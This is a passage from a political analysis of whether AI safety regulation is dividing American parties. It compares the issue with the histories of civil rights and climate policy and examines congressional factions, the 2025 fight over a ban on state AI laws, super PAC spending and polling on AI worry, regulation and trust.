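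Only one of the questions put to legislators, on autonomous weapons, comes close to asking about severe harm, and it produced the widest gap in the table, 36 points. That gap may not predict disagreement over AI safety policy, because a question about weapons draws on the parties' views on the military, which might not affect their answers about a model that escapes its developer's control.

The four triggers give a mixed prediction for a bill that requires developers to test frontier models. The problem is new, and scientists are the best-known advocates for addressing it, which should help. But a serious testing regime needs formal rules and an expert agency, and Republican and Democratic legislators were already about 30 points apart on both in 2022. The bill's policy area is not yet settled, so a sponsor could present it as national security or as consumer protection, and would probably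 get more Republican votes with the former. This prediction fits the pattern in Congress so far, but the laws on frontier developers that states passed in 2025 and 2026 provide a more direct test.

Some signs suggest that AI is becoming more closely tied to one party in the states. Brookings' *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* found that Democratic-leaning states with young populations and rich states with Democratic governors were especially likely to introduce AI bills. That finding covers bills proposed on any AI subject, though, and earlier research that Jacobson and colleagues cite found that one-party control did little to explain which states passed them.

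### How a subject becomes partisan

Political scientists have a general theory for this, and its classic case is race. In *Issue Evolution* (1989), Edward Carmines and James Stimson asked how civil rights came to divide Republicans from Democrats after once dividing each party internally. In 1964, Republican senators supported the Civil Rights Act at a higher rate than Democrats, with 27 of 33 voting for it compared with 46 of 67. Barry Goldwater, one of the six Republicans who voted no, became the party's presidential candidate a few weeks later.

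The political scientist Kyle Saunders summarises the theory in a newsletter essay, *AIPolitics 18*. He writes that, according to Carmines and Stimson, party leaders took up positions on race after 1964 for strategic reasons, and voters followed.

Saunders thinks this is only partly right. He and Alan Abramowitz argued in 1998 that change runs from the bottom up at least as much as from the top down. As party leaders became easier to tell apart over several decades, voters who already had consistent views moved to the party that matched them.

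If leaders move voters, the parties could separate on AI quickly, and Trump's "HOAX" post of September 2026 might be the start. If voters have to sort themselves, separation should be slower, because most people don't yet have settled opinions on AI to sort by. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, which found that they knew little about AI and were widely pessimistic about it. The paper also concludes that politicising AI reduces its potential to mobilise people, which would give party leaders less to gain from fighting over it. The study was done before data centres became an issue in the midterm elections, however.

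AI can become partisan along existing political divisions. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 19*, expects it to "activate existing cleavages", as trade and immigration did. Something similar happened in Colorado in 2021, when an AI bill became an insurance bill.

### The climate comparison

Climate change is the usual cautionary example, because American parties once agreed about it too. George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised during his 1988 campaign to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". In 1992 he signed the United Nations climate convention, which set no binding limits on American emissions, and the Senate approved it that October without serious opposition.

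Binding limits came up five years later, in the talks that led to the Kyoto Protocol. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution against any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or bind rich countries while exempting poorer ones. The prospect of costs ended the agreement to act, but it did not divide the parties, which both opposed such a treaty.

The parties divided over climate policy later. In 2003 a bill to cap emissions, sponsored by the Republican John McCain and the Democrat Joe Lieberman, failed in the Senate, 43–55. In 2008 McCain and Barack Obama both ran for president on a promise to cap emissions. In June 2009 the House passed a bill to do so, 219–212, with 8 Republicans in favour and 44 Democrats against. By 2022 the parties were divided even over a law that mostly handed out money. No Republican in either chamber voted for the Inflation Reduction Act,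 which included large subsidies for clean energy. Among voters, the gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who call climate change a very big problem has stayed above 40 points since at least 2016.

If AI followed the same course, today's agreement on testing and reporting would correspond to that of 1992, and disagreement would begin when a law made developers delay or abandon a profitable model.

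The main reply is that climate policy threatened a powerful industry with ties to one party. Serious limits on emissions mean selling less coal, oil and gas, so producers of those fuels had strong reason to fight them, and they gave most of their campaign money to Republicans. A duty to test models would slow AI companies down, but they could still sell their product. Their leaders are divided, and those of Anthropic and OpenAI called in 2026 for slower development, which oil executives never did for oil. AI also threatens other businesses, which may want limits on it, as the bail companies did in Idaho. Voters notice the price of petrol but would barely notice the cost of testing a frontier model.

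Some of these differences may be temporary. Jacobson and colleagues expect businesses that AI disrupts to adapt or disappear, and they report that AI developers already coordinate their lobbying more than they used to.

Another problem with the reply is that fossil fuel companies and the Republican Party grew closer as the fight over climate policy went on. In 1997 coal had powerful allies in both parties. Robert Byrd, who sponsored the resolution against Kyoto, was a Democrat from West Virginia, and many of the 44 House Democrats who voted against the climate bill in 2009 came from places that depended on coal, oil or heavy industry. So although the AI industry has no such tie to a party today, it could develop one later.

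Nvidia may be AI's closest equivalent to a coal company in climate politics, but by late 2026 its alliance with the White House had not made chip exports a partisan issue.

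## The view that the main divide runs inside the parties

Some observers think AI now divides each American party internally, as civil rights did before it divided the parties from each other. On this view, the main argument is between people who want companies to develop AI quickly and people who distrust those companies, and both parties contain many of each. The parties look less divided from each other than they do over guns or climate because neither can take a firm side without losing some of its own people.

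Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) described alliances across party lines and "fissures within them", and told readers not to expect clean party platforms on AI at the midterms. The German Marshall Fund, a think tank, reached a similar conclusion in *Making AI—and Making It Work for All* after a week of meetings with American officials and researchers. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, traces the pattern to growing populism on the left and right as technology companies became more powerful. That is how the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar came to work with the Republican senator Josh Hawley on antitrust.

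### Republican factions

Trump, his advisers and most Republican leaders in Congress want AI built fast, largely because of China. "Whoever wins AI wins," Trump said in September 2026 (Basu, 2026, *Washington's AI paralysis*). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argues that companies worried about the pace can slow down without getting Washington to slow their competitors. Others in this group simply dislike regulation. Representative Tom McClintock of California told NOTUS, "The less government is involved in this, the better."

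Populist and religious conservatives are cautious about AI for several reasons. Hawley talks most about work, and asked The Dispatch whether America would have any accountants, lawyers or truck drivers left. Brendan Steinhauser, a campaign strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Woolf in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that evangelical unease comes from the belief that God made humans in his image and that nothing should supersede them. Joe Allen, who works on Steve Bannon's podcast, called the attempt to build something greater than the human mind one of the most "blasphemous endeavors" possible. But a group of ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025 said they wanted AI developed responsibly, not slowed down.

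Defenders of state powers don't have to distrust the companies. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf she wanted her state to stay a "light touch regulation state". She opposed a federal ban on state AI laws because Texas had just passed an AI law to protect children. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, would leave deepfakes, fraud and children's safety to the states and catastrophic risks to the federal government, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. But his Utah bill, which he withdrew in 2026 and plans to bring back, would require AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents.

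Paxton and Fiefia are hard to place on a spectrum from enthusiasm for AI to distrust of its makers. That spectrum describes the quarrel between Bannon and Sacks well, but many of the Republicans who have blocked legislation were protecting their own states' laws.

### Democratic factions

Progressives are the Democrats most willing to halt advanced AI development. The bill that Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to guard against the risks, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. These Democrats also object to who owns the technology, and Sanders wants the government to take a 50% stake in the major AI companies.

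Trump too said he was open to public stakes in the companies, according to Mollenkamp's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress*. Hawley, who is much closer to Sanders on the dangers of AI, opposed the idea. He said government ownership of big technology companies would combine "some of the worst people on earth", though he was willing to consider taxing the companies. So people who distrust the companies disagree about the remedy.

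Other Democrats are anxious not to look hostile to the industry. When NOTUS emailed members of Congress to check how it had classified their views, so many Democratic offices objected that it moved about a dozen members out of its "critical" category. Some of these members worry about losing ground to China. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, also pointed to AI donors' spending on the elections. Jimmy Panetta of California, who received support from an industry committee, stresses "preserving American innovation and competitiveness".

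Supporters of audits and standards expect companies to continue building advanced AI and want someone to check the results. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia wants the federal standards agency, NIST, to lead a process for testing models. Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) reports that he called the data centre moratorium proposed by Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez "idiocy". Ted Lieu wants developers to keep the technical means to shut their systems down.

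These groups overlap, and they disagree about tactics as much as about AI. In June 2026 Lori Trahan accepted a three-year limit on state AI laws to win Republican support for a federal bill. A commission of House Democrats led by Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer replied that her draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment", although Lieu agreed with her that regulation was urgent.

### The ban on state AI laws

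In 2025 the Republican factions clashed over a federal ban on state AI laws. House Republicans put it into Trump's "One Big Beautiful Bill", a package of tax cuts and spending that needed only a simple majority in the Senate. The House Energy and Commerce Committee advanced the provision 29–24, after Democrats tried to remove it. On 22 May the House passed the package 215–214. The ban would have lasted ten years and covered state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems in interstate commerce, except laws that impose criminal penalties, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

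Many House members seem not to have noticed the ban. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, said afterwards that she hadn't known about it and would have voted no if she had. The package passed 215–214, so her no vote would have defeated it.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tied the ban to federal broadband money. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, said the text put $42 billion at risk for states that enforced AI laws, while Insurance Journal (2025) reported that it affected only access to a new $500 million fund.

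Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected. On 27 June, 17 Republican governors (2025) wrote to the leaders of Congress. They praised the rest of the bill and Trump's "vision of American AI dominance", but said they couldn't support taking away states' power to protect their citizens. As examples of such protections, they cited an Arkansas law against sexually explicit AI images of real people and a Utah law requiring companies to disclose when a customer is dealing with AI. They didn't mention testing models or preventing catastrophes.

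Cruz then negotiated with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had campaigned for children's online safety. According to Andrews's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, the ban would last five years, spare laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's images and likenesses, and stay tied to broadband money. Cruz said Trump called the deal "a terrific agreement". Critics pointed out that the ban would still have covered state laws that put burdens on AI, and expected years of lawsuits over what counted as a burden.

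Bannon and others contacted Blackburn's office in outrage, and she abandoned the deal less than a day after making it. She told the Senate that Congress had failed to pass an online privacy law and several bills on AI, while the states had passed their own laws. In the early hours of 1 July, she and Cantwell proposed an amendment to remove the ban, and the Senate approved it 99–1.

### What the 99–1 vote shows

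The vote count greatly exaggerates the agreement. Four Republican senators had openly opposed the ban from the start. Republicans held 53 seats and the Democrats were united, so four defections were just enough to remove it. Other Republicans then had little reason to go on record supporting a provision that was about to be removed. Mark Beall, a lobbyist for the AI Policy Network, told Woolf that everyone "realised that the votes weren't there". Cruz voted to remove his own measure. A vote on his compromise with Blackburn would have been much more informative, and probably much closer.

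The senators and their allies also opposed the ban for different reasons. Blackburn was concerned about children, Hawley about jobs, Greene about states' rights, and Cantwell about consumers. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who cast the only vote for the ban, said a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies while China pressed ahead. Many of the 99 senators who voted against the ban shared that concern.

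The law firm Jones Walker, in *AI After The Midterms* (2026), argues that the senators hadn't suddenly agreed on AI policy, only that blocking state law wasn't the answer at the time. Even that seems to overstate their agreement, because Cruz told reporters within weeks that the ban would "absolutely" come back.

The vote shows that a small Republican faction could defeat something the industry and the party's leaders wanted, at least when every Democrat was on its side. It shows very little about AI safety policy, because nearly all the state laws that Republicans defended dealt with children, deepfakes, consumers or copyright. A senator could easily want to keep those laws and care nothing about rules for frontier developers.

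### Executive Order 14365 and the 2026 attempts

Cruz was right that the ban on state AI rules would come back. In November 2025 the White House campaigned to put it into the annual defence bill, this time with Trump's public support. The Republican governors Ron DeSantis of Florida, Spencer Cox of Utah and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who had been Trump's press secretary, objected (Justin, *Republican governors criticize Trump push to ban state AI rules*). Thirty-six attorneys general, including those of Republican states like Tennessee, Louisiana and South Carolina, signed a letter against the ban (NAAG, *Bipartisan coalition of 36 state attorneys general opposes federal ban*). Congress left it out of the bill.

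In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of their federal broadband money. The order doesn't cancel any state law by itself. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argues that no president has the power to do that, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

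Legal pressure may still have had some effect. Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's law on high-risk AI. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed a weaker replacement based on giving people notice. Colorado businesses had been attacking the law for some time, so the lawsuits weren't the only cause.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Its proposal would let states keep enforcing general laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud. The FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and Obernolte introduced in July, would also leave state protections for minors in place. It would stop states from adding new requirements that developers disclose risks, submit to outside audits and report incidents, though Trahan now wants to let stricter state laws stand.

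The 2025 ban threatened almost every state AI law, so it united people who wanted to protect very different laws. The narrower proposals mainly override safety rules and protect many of the laws that Republican governors were defending. Some Republicans who fought the ban may find that acceptable. Fiefia already thinks catastrophic risk is a federal matter, although he objected to the bill's three-year limit, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI".

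### Campaign money in both parties

Political donations offer another way to test the view. If the main divide ran inside the parties, people who care about AI policy would have to back candidates in both and spend heavily in primaries, where a party's factions compete for its nomination. They could fund just one party if the divide ran between the parties.

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates, dominated AI-related election spending in 2026. Leading the Future started in August 2025 and copied the crypto industry's approach of punishing opponents and rewarding friends in both parties. Brad Carson and Chris Stewart's Public First started a few months later to oppose it. The totals and results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

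| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | One light federal framework in place of state laws | Stricter oversight, with state laws left in force |
| Best-known donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman | Anthropic and its chief executive Dario Amodei |
| Committee for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Committee for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
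| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

Federal filings show smaller sums, perhaps because some of the money went through nonprofit groups. The Intercept's analysis of the filings, summarised in the newsletter HR NEWS (2026), found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races.

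The Leading the Future and Public First networks spent most heavily on a contest between Democrats, the June primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future's network spent about $8.2 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law on frontier developers, and Public First's spent about $13.2 million for him. He lost by roughly four points. In North Carolina, a Public First committee spent more than $1.6 million to help Foushee, a sitting House member, beat a progressive challenger, as Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

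The spending partly fits the view, since both networks built one committee for each party and spent mostly on primaries. But industries often give to both parties just to gain access, and Leading the Future put much of its money into safe seats. Its first advertisement for a Republican, Chris Gober of Texas, called him a "Trump conservative" and didn't mention AI directly, according to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025), so his victory is weak evidence of what Republican voters think of AI rules.

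The money also doesn't separate enthusiasts from people who distrust the companies, because AI companies or their investors funded both networks. In Foushee's race, the pro-regulation network opposed a progressive, which would be surprising if progressives and safety campaigners were on the same side.

The results also don't show which side voters preferred. Democrats won the midterms so heavily that Republicans of all kinds lost, including Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, on whom two industry committees spent $4.8 million. Leading the Future had a higher success rate mostly because it spent in safe seats. It also couldn't count on the winners' support. In Florida, it spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican governor-elect, who then came out in favour of state AI rules.

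Outside the networks, the same donors clearly favoured Republicans. Miller and colleagues put contributions over the election cycle at $116 million from Andreessen and Horowitz, mainly to Republicans, and $50 million from Brockman and his wife, primarily to Republican campaigns. Ron Conway, the only named Democratic donor to Leading the Future, distanced himself from it in October. If this pattern continues, the pro-industry side will increasingly look like a Republican cause.

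### Whether factions fall in line

Divisions inside the parties may matter less once a president takes a side and gives both parties a cue. The best evidence is NOTUS's June 2026 survey, which sorted 256 members of Congress by their public statements and bills. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive towards AI, and nearly 60% of the Democrats were generally critical. Under 15% of each party took the opposite view. Seth Magaziner, a Democrat from Rhode Island, said Trump's hands-off approach had "really set things back in Congress".

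In that survey, the gap between the parties in the share of members positive towards AI is over 50 points, as wide as the gap between Democratic and Republican voters on climate change. NOTUS admits that its sorting was subjective, and it covered less than half of Congress. Someone can also be positive about AI and want states to keep their laws, as the 17 governors did. But if the main divide ran inside the parties, both should have had large groups on each side, and neither did among the members covered. The Democrats came closer, since more than a quarter of them were neither positive nor critical.

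State politicians have been less willing to follow the party's leaders in Washington. Sanders, Cox and DeSantis opposed the ban after Trump had publicly backed it, and nearly as many attorneys general signed against it in November 2025 as had done so earlier that year. State politicians had their own laws to defend, and their careers depend less on those leaders. Some Republicans in national politics have also disagreed with them. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally and the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, said in September 2026 that "we must slow down development". He was running in a swing state while public worry about AI was rising, which gave him reasons to say this that a senator from a safe seat would not have.

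A small faction can decide what becomes law. Four Republican senators were enough to defeat the ban in 2025. Democrats will hold about 56 Senate seats from January 2027, so they will need about four Republican votes to reach the 60 that end a filibuster. Hawley and a few others might provide those votes for a safety bill. Trump could still veto it, and overriding him would take about eleven Republicans in the Senate and many more in the House.

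## Whether American voters agree on rules or only on worry

Members of Congress have largely divided by party on AI, but their voters may not have. If voters agree because they face the same danger, Republicans and Democrats should be about equally worried and want similar policies. If their agreement ends once rules require trade-offs, they should still be about equally worried but disagree when pollsters ask how strictly to regulate AI and whom to trust to do it.

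Polls partly support both views. Voters in the two parties differ little on worry and more on trust, but most in both want more regulation than there is now.

The table below sets out the main questions. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) and *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (Pew Research Center, 2026) cover two of Pew's surveys. YouGov did the interviews for the University of Massachusetts poll that Eichen and colleagues wrote about, according to *Views on DEI, Trans Rights, Higher Education, and AI* (UMass Amherst, 2025). Vanderbilt University's results come from Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations*, and Annenberg's full party figures come from *Artificial Intelligence* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026).

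| Answer | Source | Dates and sample | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Anderson and Bishop | 9–15 June 2025, 5,023 adults | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| AI will threaten the future of humanity | Eichen and colleagues | 4–9 April 2025, 1,000 people | 60% | 53% | 7 |
| AI's impact on the US over ten years will be negative | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 17 February–20 March 2026, 1,330 adults | 45% | 38% | 7 |
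| Government should regulate AI strictly | Eichen and colleagues | 4–9 April 2025, 1,000 people | 66% | 54% | 12 |
| In favour of regulating AI | Axios, for Vanderbilt | 20–23 February 2026, 1,032 adults | 56% | 61% | 5 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 17 February–20 March 2026, 1,330 adults | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI | Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026, 5,119 adults | 74% | 61% | 13 |
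| Little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly | Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026, 5,119 adults | 65% | 53% | 12 |
| Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 17 February–20 March 2026, 1,330 adults | 73% | 8% | 65 |

A gap of 7 points or less could be chance in any of these polls except Pew's, which have much larger samples.

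### Worry

Pew asks people whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2025, half of each party was more concerned than excited. Republicans had been the more worried party since 2021, and in 2023 the figures were 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats. Republican concern then fell by 9 points while Democratic concern rose by 5, so the equal figures may only reflect the moment when the two trends crossed.

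Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) puts the share of all adults concerned about AI between 50% and 52% in every year from 2023 to 2026, before and after Trump returned to office. Between 2023 and 2025, though, that steady total hid opposite shifts in the two parties.

There are some signs that Democrats are now more worried about AI than Republicans. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, found in its June poll, *AI Toplines* (2026), that 61% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. Annenberg's survey, which ran from 16 June to 19 July, found that 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI to be bad for the country. Either gap could be due to chance, but Democrats were more worried in both polls.

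Annenberg also asked about particular effects of AI, and the parties differed most on subjects they had argued about for years. On the environment, 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected harm. On jobs, it was 66% and 50%. The gap was only 9 points on both children's safety online and privacy, where roughly two-thirds or more of Democrats and a clear majority of Republicans expected harm. In each party, 57% thought AI would be good for medical research. So worry about AI in general is close to non-partisan, though the partisan split over AI's effect on the environment looks a lot like the parties' ordinary disagreement about the environment.

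### Rules

In all three polls that asked a broad question about regulation, most people in each party favoured it or wanted more. The gap between the parties varied widely, and in the Vanderbilt poll Republicans were slightly more supportive than Democrats.

Part of the variation must come from how respondents understood the questions. Axios doesn't give Vanderbilt's wording, and "regulating AI" could make people think of anything from deepfakes to bioweapons. The Massachusetts pollsters asked about strict regulation, which gives people who dislike regulation a reason to say no.

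Annenberg asked whether the government had done too little, too much, or about the right amount to regulate AI. The question is partly about the government of the day, so Republicans who answered it in March 2026 were judging Trump's record. In that survey, 38% of Republicans and 13% of Democrats said the amount was about right, while 7% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats said the government had done too much. Republicans who didn't want more regulation were therefore mostly content with the current amount rather than hostile to rules. By the summer survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said too little.

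Republican voters also weren't especially attached to state regulation, even though their governors fought the ban on state laws. In the spring, 47% of Republicans said the federal government should take the lead, 15% said the states should, and more than a third weren't sure. Democrats favored the federal government over the states by 57% to 15%.

These answers give some support to the idea that a shared danger leads people to agree on remedies, but the support is weaker than it looks because none of the questions mentioned a drawback.

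### Trust and the change of president

The sharpest change in any of these polls was in how much confidence people had in the US government to regulate the use of AI effectively (Pew Research Center, 2026). In August 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or none. By February 2026, under Trump, 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats did. Republicans went from 16 points more doubtful than Democrats to 13 points less doubtful.

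The simplest explanation is that people asked about "the U.S. government" think of whoever runs it, so a new president changes what the question means to them. The question about AI in daily life names no institution, so an election gives people little reason to answer it differently.

The timing fits this explanation. In March 2025, two months after Trump took office, Pew asked 3,605 adults whether they trusted the US to regulate AI effectively, and 54% of Republicans did, compared with 36% of Democrats. The question was worded differently, so these numbers aren't exactly comparable with those from 2024 and 2026, but Republicans were already the more trusting party. In the same survey, more Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively (54%) than trusted the US, while only a third of Republicans trusted the EU.

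Loyalty to a president could explain this partisan split, but so could voters' judgments of what the government did. Democrats who want strict rules had grounds to lose confidence in an administration that fought state AI laws, and Republicans who prefer light regulation could reasonably call the same record effective.

The change of president explains the figures for companies less well, since the companies were largely the same in 2024 and 2026. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats doubted that American companies would develop AI responsibly. By 2026 the figures were 53% and 65%, though the national total stayed at 59%. Perhaps Democrats came to see the companies' leaders as Trump's allies, or stopped expecting anyone to restrain the companies. YouGov (2026), polling for *The Economist* in the same month, also found Republicans more likely than Democrats to trust AI itself.

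*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that scepticism about the government's ability to regulate AI is common in both parties. Most Republicans are still sceptical even with their own party in charge. Any testing agency would therefore start out with most of the public doubting that it could do the job, and the party with the greater doubts would probably switch when the presidency did.

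Naming politicians in a question can produce a wide gap, as Annenberg's comparison of Harris and Trump did on AI (65 points). Even so, 22% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans thought the two would have regulated AI about equally well, compared with 12% and 11% on inflation and 7% and 6% on immigration. Most people in each party had connected AI regulation with one side, but about a fifth had not yet done so.

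### How wording moves the result

The AI Policy Institute has published an unusually full set of wording tests. It isn't a neutral pollster, and it wrote in *New Polling* (2026), a release about battleground districts, that voters "want lawmakers to act". But it prints every question in full, so readers can check its claims.

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters, including 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans, taken on June 10 and 11, 2026. The respondents came from opt-in web panels, whose members sign up to take surveys, not from a random sample. The institute says YouGov repeated some of its questions in 2023 and got similar answers. With groups this size, a gap between the parties has to reach 9 or 10 points before chance is an unlikely explanation.

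Eight of the questions concerned federal oversight of advanced AI. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute stressed that support ranged from 59% to 78% whatever the wording, and called differences between the parties "negligible". The party figures for those questions are less uniform than this description suggests.

| Oversight option | Alternative offered | Democrats | Republicans |
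|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety measures | No regulation | 82% | 77% |
| Focus on safety review | Focus on AI opportunity | 74% | 62% |
| Formal review, like that for new drugs | Light-touch oversight | 76% | 64% |
| Required review before release | Voluntary review | 70% | 62% |
| Government-led safety standards | Company-led standards | 67% | 61% |
| Bill requiring safety tests before release | Oppose | 72% | 72% |
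| Formal safety review process | Oppose | 64% | 66% |
| Government testing for national security risks | Oppose | 56% | 65% |

Democrats favored regulation more than Republicans did on all five questions that offered a choice between two approaches, but on none of the three that only asked people to support or oppose a proposal. This is probably because a choice gives Republicans who dislike regulation an acceptable alternative. Only 9% of Republicans chose no regulation at all when that was the alternative, but about a quarter chose company-led standards, voluntary review, light-touch oversight or a focus on opportunity when offered one of those instead. Campaigners can therefore make the parties look united by asking people whether they support safety tests, or divided by offering a moderate hands-off option.

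The 9-point Republican lead on national security testing is harder to interpret. The question listed cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks, which may concern Republicans more than consumer protection does, but the question about safety review and AI opportunity listed the same dangers and Democrats led on that one by 12 points. The testing question also began by describing what the federal government was already doing with AI companies, and the question on formal review mentioned an executive order that White House officials were considering. Because of this wording, some Republicans may have been supporting Trump as much as the tests.

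The institute's report also understates the widest gap between the parties. It reports a gap of 11 points, on export controls, which 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats favoured. But its own tables show a gap of 17 points. When voters had to choose between no regulation and a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than today's, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose the ban. This doesn't mean they wanted a ban, because only 26% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans chose it when the alternative was mandatory safety measures. The institute interprets the first result mainly as a rejection of having no rules.

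The three statements with the highest support came without counter-arguments, and people could only agree or disagree with them. One called for a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, which 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans supported. Respondents had little reason to disagree, since they weren't told what an off switch would cost or who would be allowed to use it.

Most of the institute's other questions did include an opposing argument, usually that rules would slow American innovation or create red tape. Republican support for oversight still stayed at 61% or more on all eight questions in the table, which counts against the view that agreement collapses once someone mentions the drawbacks. However, a sentence attributed to unnamed "critics" is much less persuasive than a president who calls the danger a hoax, so the poll can't show whether Republicans would still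 want regulation if the argument against it came from someone they vote for.

Voters can also divide by party on international cooperation when a poll offers an alternative. The institute asked whether the US should work with other countries on shared standards and found a 6-point gap between the parties. Fox News (2026) offered acting independently as the other choice, and six in ten Democrats preferred to coordinate while six in ten Republicans preferred to act independently.

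### Local officials in 2022 and 2023

Elected officials have usually thought more about policy than voters have, so their answers may show where voters' opinions are heading. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 officials from counties, municipalities and townships in spring 2022 and another 504 in May and June 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys.

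Democratic and Republican officials expected much the same things from AI. Of all the officials, 83% foresaw more surveillance and 69% foresaw more misinformation. The two parties differed more over policy. Democrats were more supportive of many measures, including stronger antitrust rules, audits of hiring software, and regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair. But 72% of all the officials supported that regulation, so the difference was again one of degree.

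On the general question of whether the government should regulate AI, the gap shrank by half in a year:

| Officials who agreed | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| Gap (points) | 32 | 16 |

The 2022 gap is close to the 29-point party gap among state legislators on formal regulation earlier that year. The 2023 figures fit poorly with the expectation that the parties diverge as a subject becomes familiar, because AI became far more prominent that year and Republican officials moved towards regulation while a Democrat was in the White House.

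The researchers interviewed different officials each time, so they couldn't track changes in individuals' views. About half of the officials said they weren't well enough informed to make decisions about AI. Hatz and colleagues also cite research finding that voters tend to follow party cues on polarised subjects. If that holds for AI, policy disagreements among officials could spread to voters who don't currently disagree.

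### How much voters care

Voters who think AI is likely to drive humanity extinct seldom rank it among their main concerns. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that *The Argument*, an online magazine, ran from 29 May to 3 June 2026. Of those polled, 27% thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6% named AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and did not name AI among their top two.

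Questions that put AI directly in front of people give a very different impression. Harbath, in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, reports that 81% of voters call it essential or important for presidential candidates in 2028 to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. It costs nothing to call something important. Ranking it forces people to choose between AI and the price of food, and AI mostly loses. (The November exit poll on AI and data centres also asked about them directly.)

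When few voters care strongly about an issue, polls can hide a partisan division, because they count every respondent equally while politicians hear mostly from the people who care. Suppose 6% of each party cares strongly about AI, and that 95% of those Democrats but only 20% of those Republicans support a testing law. If 70% of everyone else in both parties supports it, the published figures would be about 72% of Democrats and 67% of Republicans, a gap most pollsters would dismiss as noise. Among the people who write to their senators and vote in primaries over AI, the gap would be 75 points.

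An ordinary poll couldn't detect this. Six per cent of the 339 Republicans in the AI Policy Institute's poll is about 20 people. Even *The Argument*'s much larger sample would contain only about 180 voters from all parties who rank AI among their top two issues.

People who don't think much about a subject also give less settled answers. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in the spring and again in the summer. On AI's expected impact on the country, the correlation between their spring and summer answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everybody kept the same position relative to the others. On data centres it was 0.55. Some of the change is ordinary survey noise, but opinions this unsettled leave party leaders plenty of room to shape them.

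Data centres, however, show that a subject can gain attention without dividing the parties further. Between the spring and summer surveys, opposition to building one nearby rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans, so the gap narrowed slightly. But people can see a data centre and hear their neighbours complain about it. They have no such experience of frontier model testing, so they are more likely to need somebody to tell them what to think about safety rules.

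## How American legislators have voted on rules for frontier developers

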